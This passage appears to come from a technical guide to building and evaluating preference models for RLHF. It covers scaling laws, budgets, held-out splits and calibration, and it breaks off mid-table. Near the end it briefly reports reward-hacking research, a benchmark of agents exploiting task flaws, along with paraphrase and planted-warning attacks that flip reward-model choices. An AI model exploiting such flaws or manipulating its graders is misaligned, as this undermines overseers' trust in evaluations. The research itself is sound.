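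Their 70-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer to questions with a checkable solution 72.9% of the time, up from 65.7% for the chat model it started from. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, it scored 66.3%, up from 65.9%. The training in reasoning barely improved its predictions of what people prefer, which isn't surprising because that training used no human preferences.

### Combining several judgements

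A generative preference model can judge the same comparison repeatedly and reason differently each time, whereas a scalar one gives the same score every time. If the output is a verdict, the developer takes a majority vote. Whitehouse and colleagues took 32 samples, which raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points for their 70-billion-parameter model and 1.5 points for their 8-billion-parameter one.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles for each prompt, criticises the responses and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It samples several judgements and adds up their scores, which helps with close pairs like the basil answers. One judgement might give both responses a 7, but over 32 judgements A might total 226 and B 209. A second, scalar model can also grade the judgements so that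 only the better half count towards the totals.

The team compared this with a scalar model built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model and trained on all the data that suited it.

| Model | Human votes | Correct answers | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 68.3% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Generative, one judgement | 64.7% | 59.8% | 86.0% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
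| Generative, 32 judgements | 65.3% | 60.4% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Generative, best 16 of 32 | 67.2% | 63.2% | 90.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

The generative model scores higher on average, but the scalar model predicts human votes better, even when compared with 32 filtered judgements from the generative model. The scalar model also does better on checkable answers, so written reasoning doesn't always help with them. The team suggests that scalar models pick up hidden features of such answers, while a generative model needs stronger reasoning to check them. On these figures, the scalar model is the better option for a developer who mainly wants to predict people's choices.

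Scalar judgements also take less compute. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA estimate that a scalar judgement takes as much compute as generating one token, while a written one can take as much as generating hundreds. At 500 tokens per judgement, sampling 32 judgements for one comparison takes 16,000 tokens. Ranking many responses pair by pair multiplies that total, although DeepSeek-GRM avoids this by scoring several responses at once. Liu and colleagues say that the compute required hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Developers can reduce the waiting time, but not the total compute, by running the samples in parallel or having the policy write its next batch while the preference model judges the last one.

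Written verdicts suit jobs with fewer, higher-stakes judgements, such as helping a person review difficult comparisons. The explanation is useful in itself there, provided the reviewer checks it.

### Whether the scores follow the request

People differ in what they want from a task and in how they phrase it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests both kinds of variation with 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses in different styles, and each response has a prompt written to make it the best choice. For a definition of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Every prompt comes in three phrasings.

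| Model | Accuracy on pairs | Picks the best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235B, ranks all four responses at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3, 235B, scores each response separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranks the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings. The small scalar model matched a generative model about 30 times its size on accuracy and was far more consistent. In reinforcement learning, an inconsistent model would reward the same response differently because of a trivial change in wording.

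A preference model can be consistent without being good. A model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the longest response would have a consistency score of 100%. Two other models in the test had consistency scores of 56% and 59%, similar to the Skywork model's, but were right on only about 55% of pairs.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the generative approach, because Zhou and Li gave the 235-billion-parameter model instructions for judging but didn't train it as a preference model. The results therefore don't show how a model trained like RM-R1 would do at that size. And because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, the test measures whether a model follows a stated request for a style, which is only part of predicting what people will choose.

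### Small settings that matter

**Passes over the data.** Developers usually make only one pass over the data when training with a pairwise loss, because a large network soon starts to memorise individual comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues used one pass for pairwise training and two for regression. Afsharrad and colleagues made eight passes, but saved copies of the model during training and kept one that did well on validation data. A developer who does this needs a separate set of comparisons for the final test.

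The **learning rate** sets how far each step changes the network's weights, and preference models need a low one. NVIDIA's best pairwise and regression models used rates between 0.000001 and 0.000003. The ordinal models also used 0.000001 for the network, but 0.001 for the cut-offs.

**The token used for scoring.** The scoring layer should read the same end marker in every response. Afsharrad and colleagues made sure each response ended with one such marker and removed any that appeared earlier. The program that later scores the policy's responses has to format them the same way.

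**Response order.** A model that compares two responses directly should see each pair in both orders. This raised the RewardBench score of NVIDIA's written-verdict model by 1.3 points.

During preference pre-training, Askell's team added a language-modelling loss, which trained the network to predict the better response token by token. Ranking millions of forum answers does little to maintain the network's general language ability, and the extra loss helps preserve it.

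## Choosing model size and amount of data

Builders who have settled on a loss can spend what is left of their budget on more comparisons or on a larger network. Bai and colleagues considered this choice in 2022 and fitted a formula to the accuracy of their preference models on helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 72%.

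### The exchange rate for helpfulness data

The two coefficients imply that multiplying the data by some factor raises accuracy as much as multiplying the parameters by that factor to the power 15/7, or about 2.14. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises accuracy as much as using 4.4 times the parameters, and using ten times the comparisons raises it as much as using about 140 times the parameters. Doubling the parameters raises accuracy as much as using 38% more data.

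These ratios are the same for any base of logarithm, but the size of the gains depends on the base, which Bai's team didn't state. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point of accuracy and doubling the parameters adds 0.5. If they are base 10, the gains are 0.45 and 0.2 points. Returns diminish quickly in both cases. Even with natural logarithms, raising accuracy from 72% to 80% through data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons, or 17 million.

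The formula's reference point of 100 billion parameters is about twice the size of the largest model the team trained. The team made one pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, so accuracy partway through a run was roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. All the models had also been through preference pre-training, and a model without it might need more comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

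When Bai's team trained on the summary comparisons that Stiennon's group had collected, the learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and neither the formula nor any other simple one fitted them. The team wondered whether this was because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries.

### Other datasets give other rates

Stiennon and colleagues had measured scaling on the same summaries two years earlier, using seven models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the data, so a builder who relied on the helpfulness formula would have misallocated the budget between the two.

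Larger models may predict preferences between summaries better because they are better at checking a summary against the original post. When Stiennon's group swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their 1.3-billion-parameter model picked the correct version 92.9% of the time, and their 6.7-billion-parameter model 97.2%. On summaries of news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the larger model agreed with the labellers in 66.5% of comparisons and the smaller one in 62.4%. The labellers agreed with one another in 66.9%.

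In the formula, extra data also helps every model equally. But Shen and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters gained less from each doubling of the data than smaller ones did, on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. The gain also varied by dataset, with the highest average on SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling.

There may also be a minimum amount of data below which size hardly matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large preference model supplied the labels in place of people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance, and larger models did not need much less data to pass this threshold. Newer base models seem to need less, since the one in the *ABC-Align* experiments reached 64% accuracy with roughly 800 trusted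 labels.

More recent evidence on size comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose developers trained models of several sizes on the same 26 million curated pairs. The results for the Qwen3 family were:

| Parameters | Chatbot Arena votes predicted | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.3% | 70.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 75.2 |
| 4 billion | 69.5% | 77.8 |
| 8 billion | 70.6% | 79.3 |

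Each doubling of model size added an average of about 1.4 points on human votes. The smallest model still predicted slightly more votes correctly than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, so better data made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, at least on this test. The 70-billion-parameter model remained ahead on the benchmark average, with 73.8. The choice of base model also mattered more than size. The Llama 3.1 version beat the Qwen3 model of the same size by 6.7 points, which was more than the whole gain from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

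### Gains from scale depend on the test

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained *WorldPM* models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on forum votes. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, none of which came from the forum.

The loss fell steadily for all three models on pairs with planted flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. Pairs with checkable answers in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following were much harder. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six sets of these pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder ones, including graduate-level science questions. Only the largest model improved on all six.

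More training did not help models of any size predict subjective preferences. The loss soon levelled off or rose, whether the labels came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, NVIDIA's trained annotators or GPT-4. The 1.5-billion-parameter model differed clearly from the others, but the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models performed similarly.

The two teams tested different things, which can explain the apparent conflict with Bai's steady gains. Bai's held-out comparisons were in-distribution, made by the same crowdworkers in the same kind of conversation as the training data, so every further comparison taught the model more about the people it would be tested on. Wang's models learned from forum voters and had to predict the choices of other people judging other kinds of text. Once a model has learned what the two groups have in common, more forum votes mostly teach it the habits of forum users.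 *WorldPM*'s results support this explanation, because accuracy on held-out forum votes kept rising with both data and model size.

Length and formatting account for part of the difference. The forum-trained models relied on them less as training continued, while the Arena voters and GPT-4 still favoured them. After a statistical adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled sets, but more forum data still didn't help. The team suspects that forum users and the test raters also differ in ways it did not measure.

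Wang's team saw a benefit of model size on human votes once they trained models directly on preference data, without the forum stage. These are the team's style-adjusted results for Arena votes and for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions where one response is right and the other wrong.

| Training data | Pairs | Arena votes: 7B | Arena votes: 72B | Exam questions: 7B | Exam questions: 72B |
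|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 79.0% |

The larger model gained 1.4 to 2.0 points on votes, or about half a point per doubling, which is close to what Bai's formula predicts with natural logarithms. On exam questions it gained 7 to 11 points. Builders whose users mostly ask for facts or code therefore have a much stronger reason to choose a larger model than those whose users want advice or conversation. The effect of the amount of data can't be isolated because the rows also differ in the source of the data. Still, going from 7,000 human-labelled pairs to 100,000 AI-labelled ones added almost nothing on votes.

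Scaling curves can also contain jumps. After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly while its gradients briefly spiked. Wang's team interpreted this as the model learning a more general representation of preferences. The evidence comes from a single run, though, and most builders will never have enough data to see such a jump.

### What the policy gains

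A preference model's accuracy matters only because it helps produce a better policy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much policy improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They treat training a policy as choosing the best from a pool of responses whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

1. The best of n random responses is better than the average one by at most σ√(2 ln n), which grows very slowly as n increases.
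2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this simple model the labels reveal nothing about any others.
3. Only a fraction p of those responses will suit the prompt at hand, so the expected gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

If p is 1%, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons and 4.1 with 200,000. A real preference model can judge responses unlike those it has seen, which the theory accounts for only crudely, through p. The number of comparisons also limits how far a policy can safely move from its starting point.

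Aouad's team used an open 70-billion-parameter preference model in place of human annotators. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels, then recorded the best result each could achieve with best-of-N. For the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of log M, where M is the number of labels, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, but the square-root curve fitted significantly better for the two larger models. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

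On this curve, going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons gives about 80% as much improvement as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but requires 50 times as many new labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The evidence on the size of the preference model is more mixed. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained 9-billion-parameter policies against preference models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. With PPO and four responses per prompt, the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and knowledge rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller preference model and to 53.5 with the larger one. However, the smaller preference model did clearly better on a test of general chat quality. The team suspects that the larger one had fitted the noise in the human labels. A builder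 with noisy comparisons should therefore check that a larger model does better on held-out data.

### Scaling generative preference models

A preference model that writes its verdicts may need to be large to reason well about a comparison. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* using short stories, which have no correct answer to check against.

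One study started with 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, ranked by votes, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which story in each pair had more votes. This reference model matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label nearly 22,000 further pairs, and trained smaller judge models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They trained some judges to give only a verdict by imitating the labels, and others to reason first, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

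The team then used each judge to train a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online direct preference optimization, in which the policy writes two new stories, the judge picks one and the policy learns from the choice. The reference model compared the resulting stories, and the team converted that model's choices into Elo ratings. It averaged each run's five highest ratings and fitted these averages to the logarithms of policy size and judge size.

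| Judge | Elo gain from doubling the policy | Elo gain from doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning first | 119 | 116 |

A gain of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons against the earlier policy. The fit explained 95% of the variation, but it used six coefficients for only 16 combinations of judge and policy, so it describes these runs better than it predicts new ones. The experiments did not vary the number of training pairs, so generative preference models still have no comparable law for data.

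Enlarging the judge could still help when it was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the rating rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. When 12 billion parameters were divided between policy and judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge if the judge gave only verdicts, but worse if it reasoned.

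Reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges on held-out story pairs at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for their lead excluded zero. An intermediate version of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Builders choosing among such judges should first train a policy briefly against each finalist.

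These ratings all depend on the reference model, a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so they may favour policies trained by similar models. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two types of policy, it preferred those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the advantage. The highly rated stories had also become formulaic. In one setting, 94% of those from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line. No person rated the stories, so the study can't show that verdict-only judges lead to writing that people prefer.

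The two types of judge differed in training method as well as output, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the gap. The finding that larger judges help is better supported because it held for both types, although it too depends on the reference model's judgements.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A fixed number of labels can cover a few responses to each of many prompts or many responses to each of a few prompts. Hou and colleagues tested this with 11,000 mathematics questions and solutions labelled right or wrong. In one series they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. The smallest dataset in each series had about 55,000 labels.

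For the same number of labels, adding questions consistently worked better than adding solutions per question. In the tests, each preference model chose the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems, and the advantage of more questions was larger with 64. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. This is probably because further solutions to a problem repeat the same few correct methods and common mistakes, while a new problem brings new ones.

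People's preferences may behave differently. Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on who reads it, but a request for advice can have many good answers that appeal to different people. More responses to the same prompt may therefore help the model learn differences in taste that it would otherwise miss. Aouad's experiments don't show whether this happens, because every prompt had 300 pairs. The datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, so the reported gains from more comparisons came entirely from adding prompts.

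An annotator who has already read a long prompt can compare another pair of responses to it more quickly, and so more cheaply, than a pair for a new prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* recommends 50,000 to 100,000 prompts with four to eight responses each, though it cites no experiment for these numbers. A cautious builder would spend most of the budget on new prompts, collect extra responses for a few hundred of them, and check on held-out prompts whether the extra responses help.

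### A worked budget

Suppose a builder has 20,000 comparisons, a preference model with 8 billion parameters and $50,000 to spend. At $1.50 per comparison, close to the estimate by Banerjee's group, the money buys about 33,000 more, for a total of 53,000. The alternative is to keep the data and use a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. The published rates predict these gains in accuracy:

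| Basis for the estimate | 33,000 more comparisons | 72 billion parameters instead of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bai's helpfulness formula, natural logarithms | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Bai's helpfulness formula, base 10 | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Stiennon's summaries | 1.6 points | 5.7 points |
| *WorldPM*'s Arena votes, 7 to 72 billion | no clean estimate | 1.4 to 2.0 points |

The 5.7-point gain is extrapolated beyond Stiennon's largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and disagreement between labellers would probably prevent a gain that large. Even under Bai's formula, which is more favourable to data, the two options are about equal.

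The larger model, however, costs far more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and scoring takes two. If each response and its prompt total 1,000 tokens, 20,000 comparisons contain 40 million tokens. On a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training the larger model once would take about 12 chip-hours and cost $36. Scoring a million responses during reinforcement learning would take 100 chip-hours and cost $300, compared with $33 for the smaller model.

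Real projects repeat both steps many times, but even 20 rounds would cost less than $7,000, so the builder could use the larger model and still buy nearly 29,000 comparisons. The combination would add about 2.9 points under Bai's formula with natural logarithms, almost twice as much as either option alone. Doubling the data adds more points than doubling the parameters under that formula, but it also costs far more. The larger model is also less affected by a badly chosen mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

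The calculation changes if the preference model has to run every time someone uses the product. With best-of-16 and a million requests a day, scoring with the larger model would cost about $4,800 a day, compared with $530 for the smaller one. The difference would use up $50,000 in less than two weeks, so the builder should keep the smaller model and spend the money on comparisons.

The price of a label is also very uncertain. At $0.50, within the range that Skywork's developers reported, $50,000 buys 100,000 comparisons, and Bai's formula with natural logarithms predicts a gain of 2.7 points. At $5, the top of the range in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the same budget buys 10,000 comparisons, and the predicted gain is 0.6 points.

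A pilot on the builder's own data is a better guide than any of these rates and costs very little. The builder could set aside 3,000 of the existing comparisons for testing, train both sizes of model on 4,000, 8,000 and 17,000 of the rest, and plot the six accuracies. With 3,000 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a difference of 1.5 points between two models may be partly luck. If the larger model is clearly more accurate, the builder should adopt it before ordering more labels. If it isn't, and accuracy is still rising with each doubling of the data, the builder should put the whole $50,000 towards comparisons, buying them in batches so that they can stop when accuracy stops improving.

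## Measuring accuracy and calibration on held-out comparisons

The pilot just described depends on its 3,000 test comparisons. If some of them overlap with the training data, the measured accuracy will be too high. If they all come from one source, the result will be a poor guide to accuracy on other sources. A builder therefore needs to choose the test set before training anything.

### Splitting the data

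Setting aside a random 5% of comparisons for testing leaks information between the training and test sets when the comparisons come from conversations. A conversation in HH-RLHF typically contains about four comparisons and always continues from the response the worker picked. Suppose a worker prefers response A to response B on the third turn. The prompt for the fourth turn then contains A but not B. If the fourth-turn comparison is in the training set and the third-turn one is in the test set, the model has already been trained on text containing A, which may affect its score. The four comparisons also share a topic and a worker. Under a random 95/5 split, a test comparison from such a conversation has a more than 99.9% chance of having at least one of the other three in the training set.

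The remedy is to put all comparisons from the same conversation, or from the same prompt in single-turn data, in either the training set or the held-out set. In Community Alignment, picking the best of four responses produces three comparisons with the same winner, so a model trained on two of them has already learned to score that winner highly before it is tested on the third.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem but are harder to spot. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents exploit flaws in machine-learning tasks, notes that searching for matching strings misses paraphrased test items. Leaks also occur between published datasets. *OpenReward* (2025) found that the training data of several preference models, including RM-R1, overlapped substantially with RewardBench's test cases, so these models' scores on that benchmark may be too high.

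A sound procedure looks like this:

1. Group prompts that are identical or nearly so, and treat each group as one unit.
2. Within each data source, assign whole conversations or prompt groups at random to a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Use the validation set for every choice, such as the learning rate, the data mix or when to stop. Use the test set once, on the finished model.
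4. Report accuracy separately for each source, with the number of comparisons and the number of conversations.

Keeping a separate validation set matters because repeated testing also leaks information about the test set into the choice of model. Suppose a builder tries 20 versions of a model, all of which would get 72% on unlimited data, on the same 2,000 comparisons. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score almost 74% on average, by luck. Real versions make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

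Separate accuracy figures for each source are necessary because a pooled figure depends on the mix of sources in the test. A model that gets 80% on summaries and 65% on conversation scores 72.5% on an even mix and 68% if four-fifths of the test is conversation. Accuracy can also differ between subjects within a source. In the test of response styles by Zhou and Li, the best scalar model got 65.9% of pairs right on reasoning tasks, about 7 points below the results for chat and safety. By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy hardly varied with position in the conversation, except that their models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange.

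Builders also need a rule for ties, where both responses get the same score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts ties as half right, whereas *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for estimating a preference model's uncertainty, counts them as wrong. Scalar models rarely produce exact ties, but a generative model that gives whole-number scores might tie on 10% of pairs, and the choice of rule would then change its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

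### How much of the result is luck

A test set is a sample, so another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different accuracy. For n independent comparisons and an accuracy of p, the standard error is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of such samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. At 72%, the margins are:

| Test comparisons | Standard error | 95% margin |
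|---|---|---|
| 320 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | ±2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | ±1.2 points |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | ±0.6 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. The first row shows the size of the sample that Bai and colleagues labelled themselves. With a margin of about 5 points, their suspicion that the sample was unlucky is quite plausible.

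The formula underestimates the standard error when comparisons come in groups. If a model misinterprets the user's request on the first turn, it will probably misjudge later turns too, so four comparisons from one conversation carry less information than four from different conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction that includes the covariance between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

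For conversations of equal length, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of comparisons in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.26, and the margin on 5,000 comparisons grows from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

### Comparing two models

When two preference models are tested on the same comparisons, Miller recommends working with the differences between their results on individual items. This removes the variation the models share because many comparisons are easy or hard for both. Suppose model A scores 73% and model B scores 71.5% on the same 2,000 comparisons, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Treating the scores as separate samples leaves the shared variation in and gives a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of only 1.1.

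| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,295 | 165 |
| A wrong | 135 | 405 |

Only the 300 comparisons on which one model was right and the other wrong help to separate them. If the models were equally good, each of the 300 would be like a coin toss, and the gap between heads and tails would have a standard deviation of √300, or 17.3. The actual gap is 30:

z = (165 − 135) / √(165 + 135) = 1.73

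A leads B by 1.5 points with a margin of error of 1.7, so B could still be slightly better. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. This result is too weak to choose between them, and a builder could reasonably take whichever is cheaper to run.

If A really is 1.5 points better and the two models keep disagreeing on 15% of comparisons, a test needs about 5,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. The test must be larger if the models disagree more often. If A and B had disagreed on 600 comparisons, with A right on 315 and B right on 285, the difference would still be 1.5 points, but z would be only 1.2. The correction for groups applies here too, using the difference between the models on each comparison instead of a single model's result.

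Ten candidates make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a builder who tested every pair at the usual 5% level would expect about two false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once. For two models, the extended test gives the same answer as Miller's method.

### Checking the predicted chances

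Calibration, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the score gap. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by 0.5 should win 62% of the time, and one that leads by 2 should win 88%. To check, a builder groups the held-out comparisons by score gap and counts how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. These results for three models on 1,000 comparisons are invented:

| Score gap | Comparisons | Predicted wins | Well-calibrated model | Over-confident model | Under-confident model |
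|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 400 | 62% | 61% | 56% | 68% |
| About 1 | 300 | 73% | 74% | 62% | 82% |
| About 2 | 200 | 88% | 87% | 73% | 95% |
| About 3 | 100 | 95% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between the predicted and observed rates, with each group weighted by its share of the comparisons. For the over-confident model it is 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 13, or 10 points. It is 1 point for the well-calibrated model and about 7 for the under-confident one.

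Small test sets exaggerate calibration error. When 1,000 comparisons are split into ten equal groups, chance alone produces an error of about 3 percentage points, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Bai's team normally held out 5% of its data, or about 7,000 comparisons from the first two tranches. To measure calibration, it held out 35%, or about 49,000, and trained on the other 65%.

The order of the responses can also distort the calculation. Many datasets store the preferred response first, so the first response always wins. If a program then groups pairs by the predicted chance that the first response wins, the observed rate will be 100% even where the model predicted 30%. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting every pair twice, the second time with the order and label reversed. Grouping by the lead of the higher-scoring response, as in the table, has the same effect.

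A uniform error like those in the table is easy to correct. Halving the over-confident model's scores turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 1, for which the formula predicts 73%, matching people's choices. The builder can find the best multiplier on the validation set. The correction leaves accuracy unchanged but affects reinforcement learning. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty, so training a policy on over-confident scores penalises movement less than people's choices justify.

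A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which response people prefer. But when *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested preference models on RewardBench 2, where they pick the best of four responses, the well-calibrated models were usually accurate too, though some did better on one measure than on the other.

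*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports results for 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench. The baseline had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7 points. One version of the paper's method reached 81.0% accuracy with an error of 10.6 points, and another reached 90.9% with an error of 5.2 points. The paper grouped scores into three quality levels before calculating these errors, so they aren't comparable with calibration errors calculated from ordinary score gaps.

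The effect of size on calibration is less clear. In *RewardUQ*, models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters both had errors below 10 points. The smaller models made more predictions near 50% and were slightly over-confident when their predictions were further from 50%. Yet the paper attributes larger models' diminishing gains on its combined score to over-confidence.

Bai's team found that preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, so people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied. When a model is well calibrated, a rise in a policy's average score predicts how often people will prefer its new responses. Bai's team said this holds only if the users resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range that the calibration test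 covered.

### Two good responses are harder to judge

Average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on high-scoring responses. Bai's team kept only the comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised it. The team gave three reasons, which also apply to the later tranches of its data. The differences between the responses are subtler, the model has few very good responses to learn from, and the scores are closer together.

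Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a model with no weakness, because the formula predicts that the higher-scoring response wins only 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5. The calibration table can help separate this from the other two explanations. For high-scoring pairs with a gap of about 0.5, the builder can check how often the higher-scoring response won. If it won close to 62% of the time, the pairs are just close in score. If it won 54% of the time, the model is worse at judging good responses, and the builder needs more comparisons of that kind or a larger network. Bai's team did not publish this breakdown.

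Scores have no common zero point across prompts, so a high threshold may select certain kinds of prompt as well as good responses. Choosing pairs by the policy that generated the responses avoids this problem, and in Bai's data accuracy was also lowest on responses from the newest policies.

Whatever the cause, the preference model ranks a policy's responses less reliably as the policy improves, so Bai's team expected diminishing returns from further reinforcement learning.

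### What a random split cannot reveal

In a random split, the test comparisons come from the same workers, kinds of prompt and language models as the training comparisons. If the workers have a bad habit, the test labels reflect it too, and the preference model scores higher for learning it.

Bai's team therefore also used a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Anthropic researchers had prepared for earlier work. Its preference models got 86% right. The team developing Google's Pathways language model had reported that people averaged 75% on the same set. The answer key recorded what Anthropic's researchers thought best, so the higher score doesn't show that the models had better judgement than people in general. The better response was also probably clearer in these pairs than in those from ordinary conversations, where accuracy was much lower.

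The largest preference model was confidently wrong in three comparisons. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests a search. The other claims to have searched and explains the Electoral College fluently, but gives the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. The correct figures are 538 and 270. The model strongly favoured the second response.

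Bai's team pointed out that a person had written the false answer, whereas the training data contained only text from language models. The labels may have contributed just as much to the error. Workers who often preferred responses with dead links might well have chosen the polished but false answer too. If so, the model predicted their preference correctly, and no test using their labels would have counted its choice as an error. Builders who care about honesty need some comparisons labelled by people who have checked the facts.

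Held-out comparisons can also miss a model's sensitivity to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for small changes that reverse a model's choice. In one method, a program found the words that most influenced each score and had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, repeating this until the choice flipped. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response, saying that it might be harmful or misleading, and a reassurance to the worse one. With these additions, one model preferred the wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence.

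A warning like that might put people off too, so the paraphrases are the fairer test. But because they are deliberate attacks, they show that reversals exist, not how common they are. To estimate the frequency, a builder can paraphrase a few hundred test pairs without looking at the scores and count how many choices change.

### Testing on other datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when the test data comes from a different dataset from the training data. Among other models, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of three helpfulness datasets and tested each version on all three. They averaged the results over three training runs.

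| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF helpfulness | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
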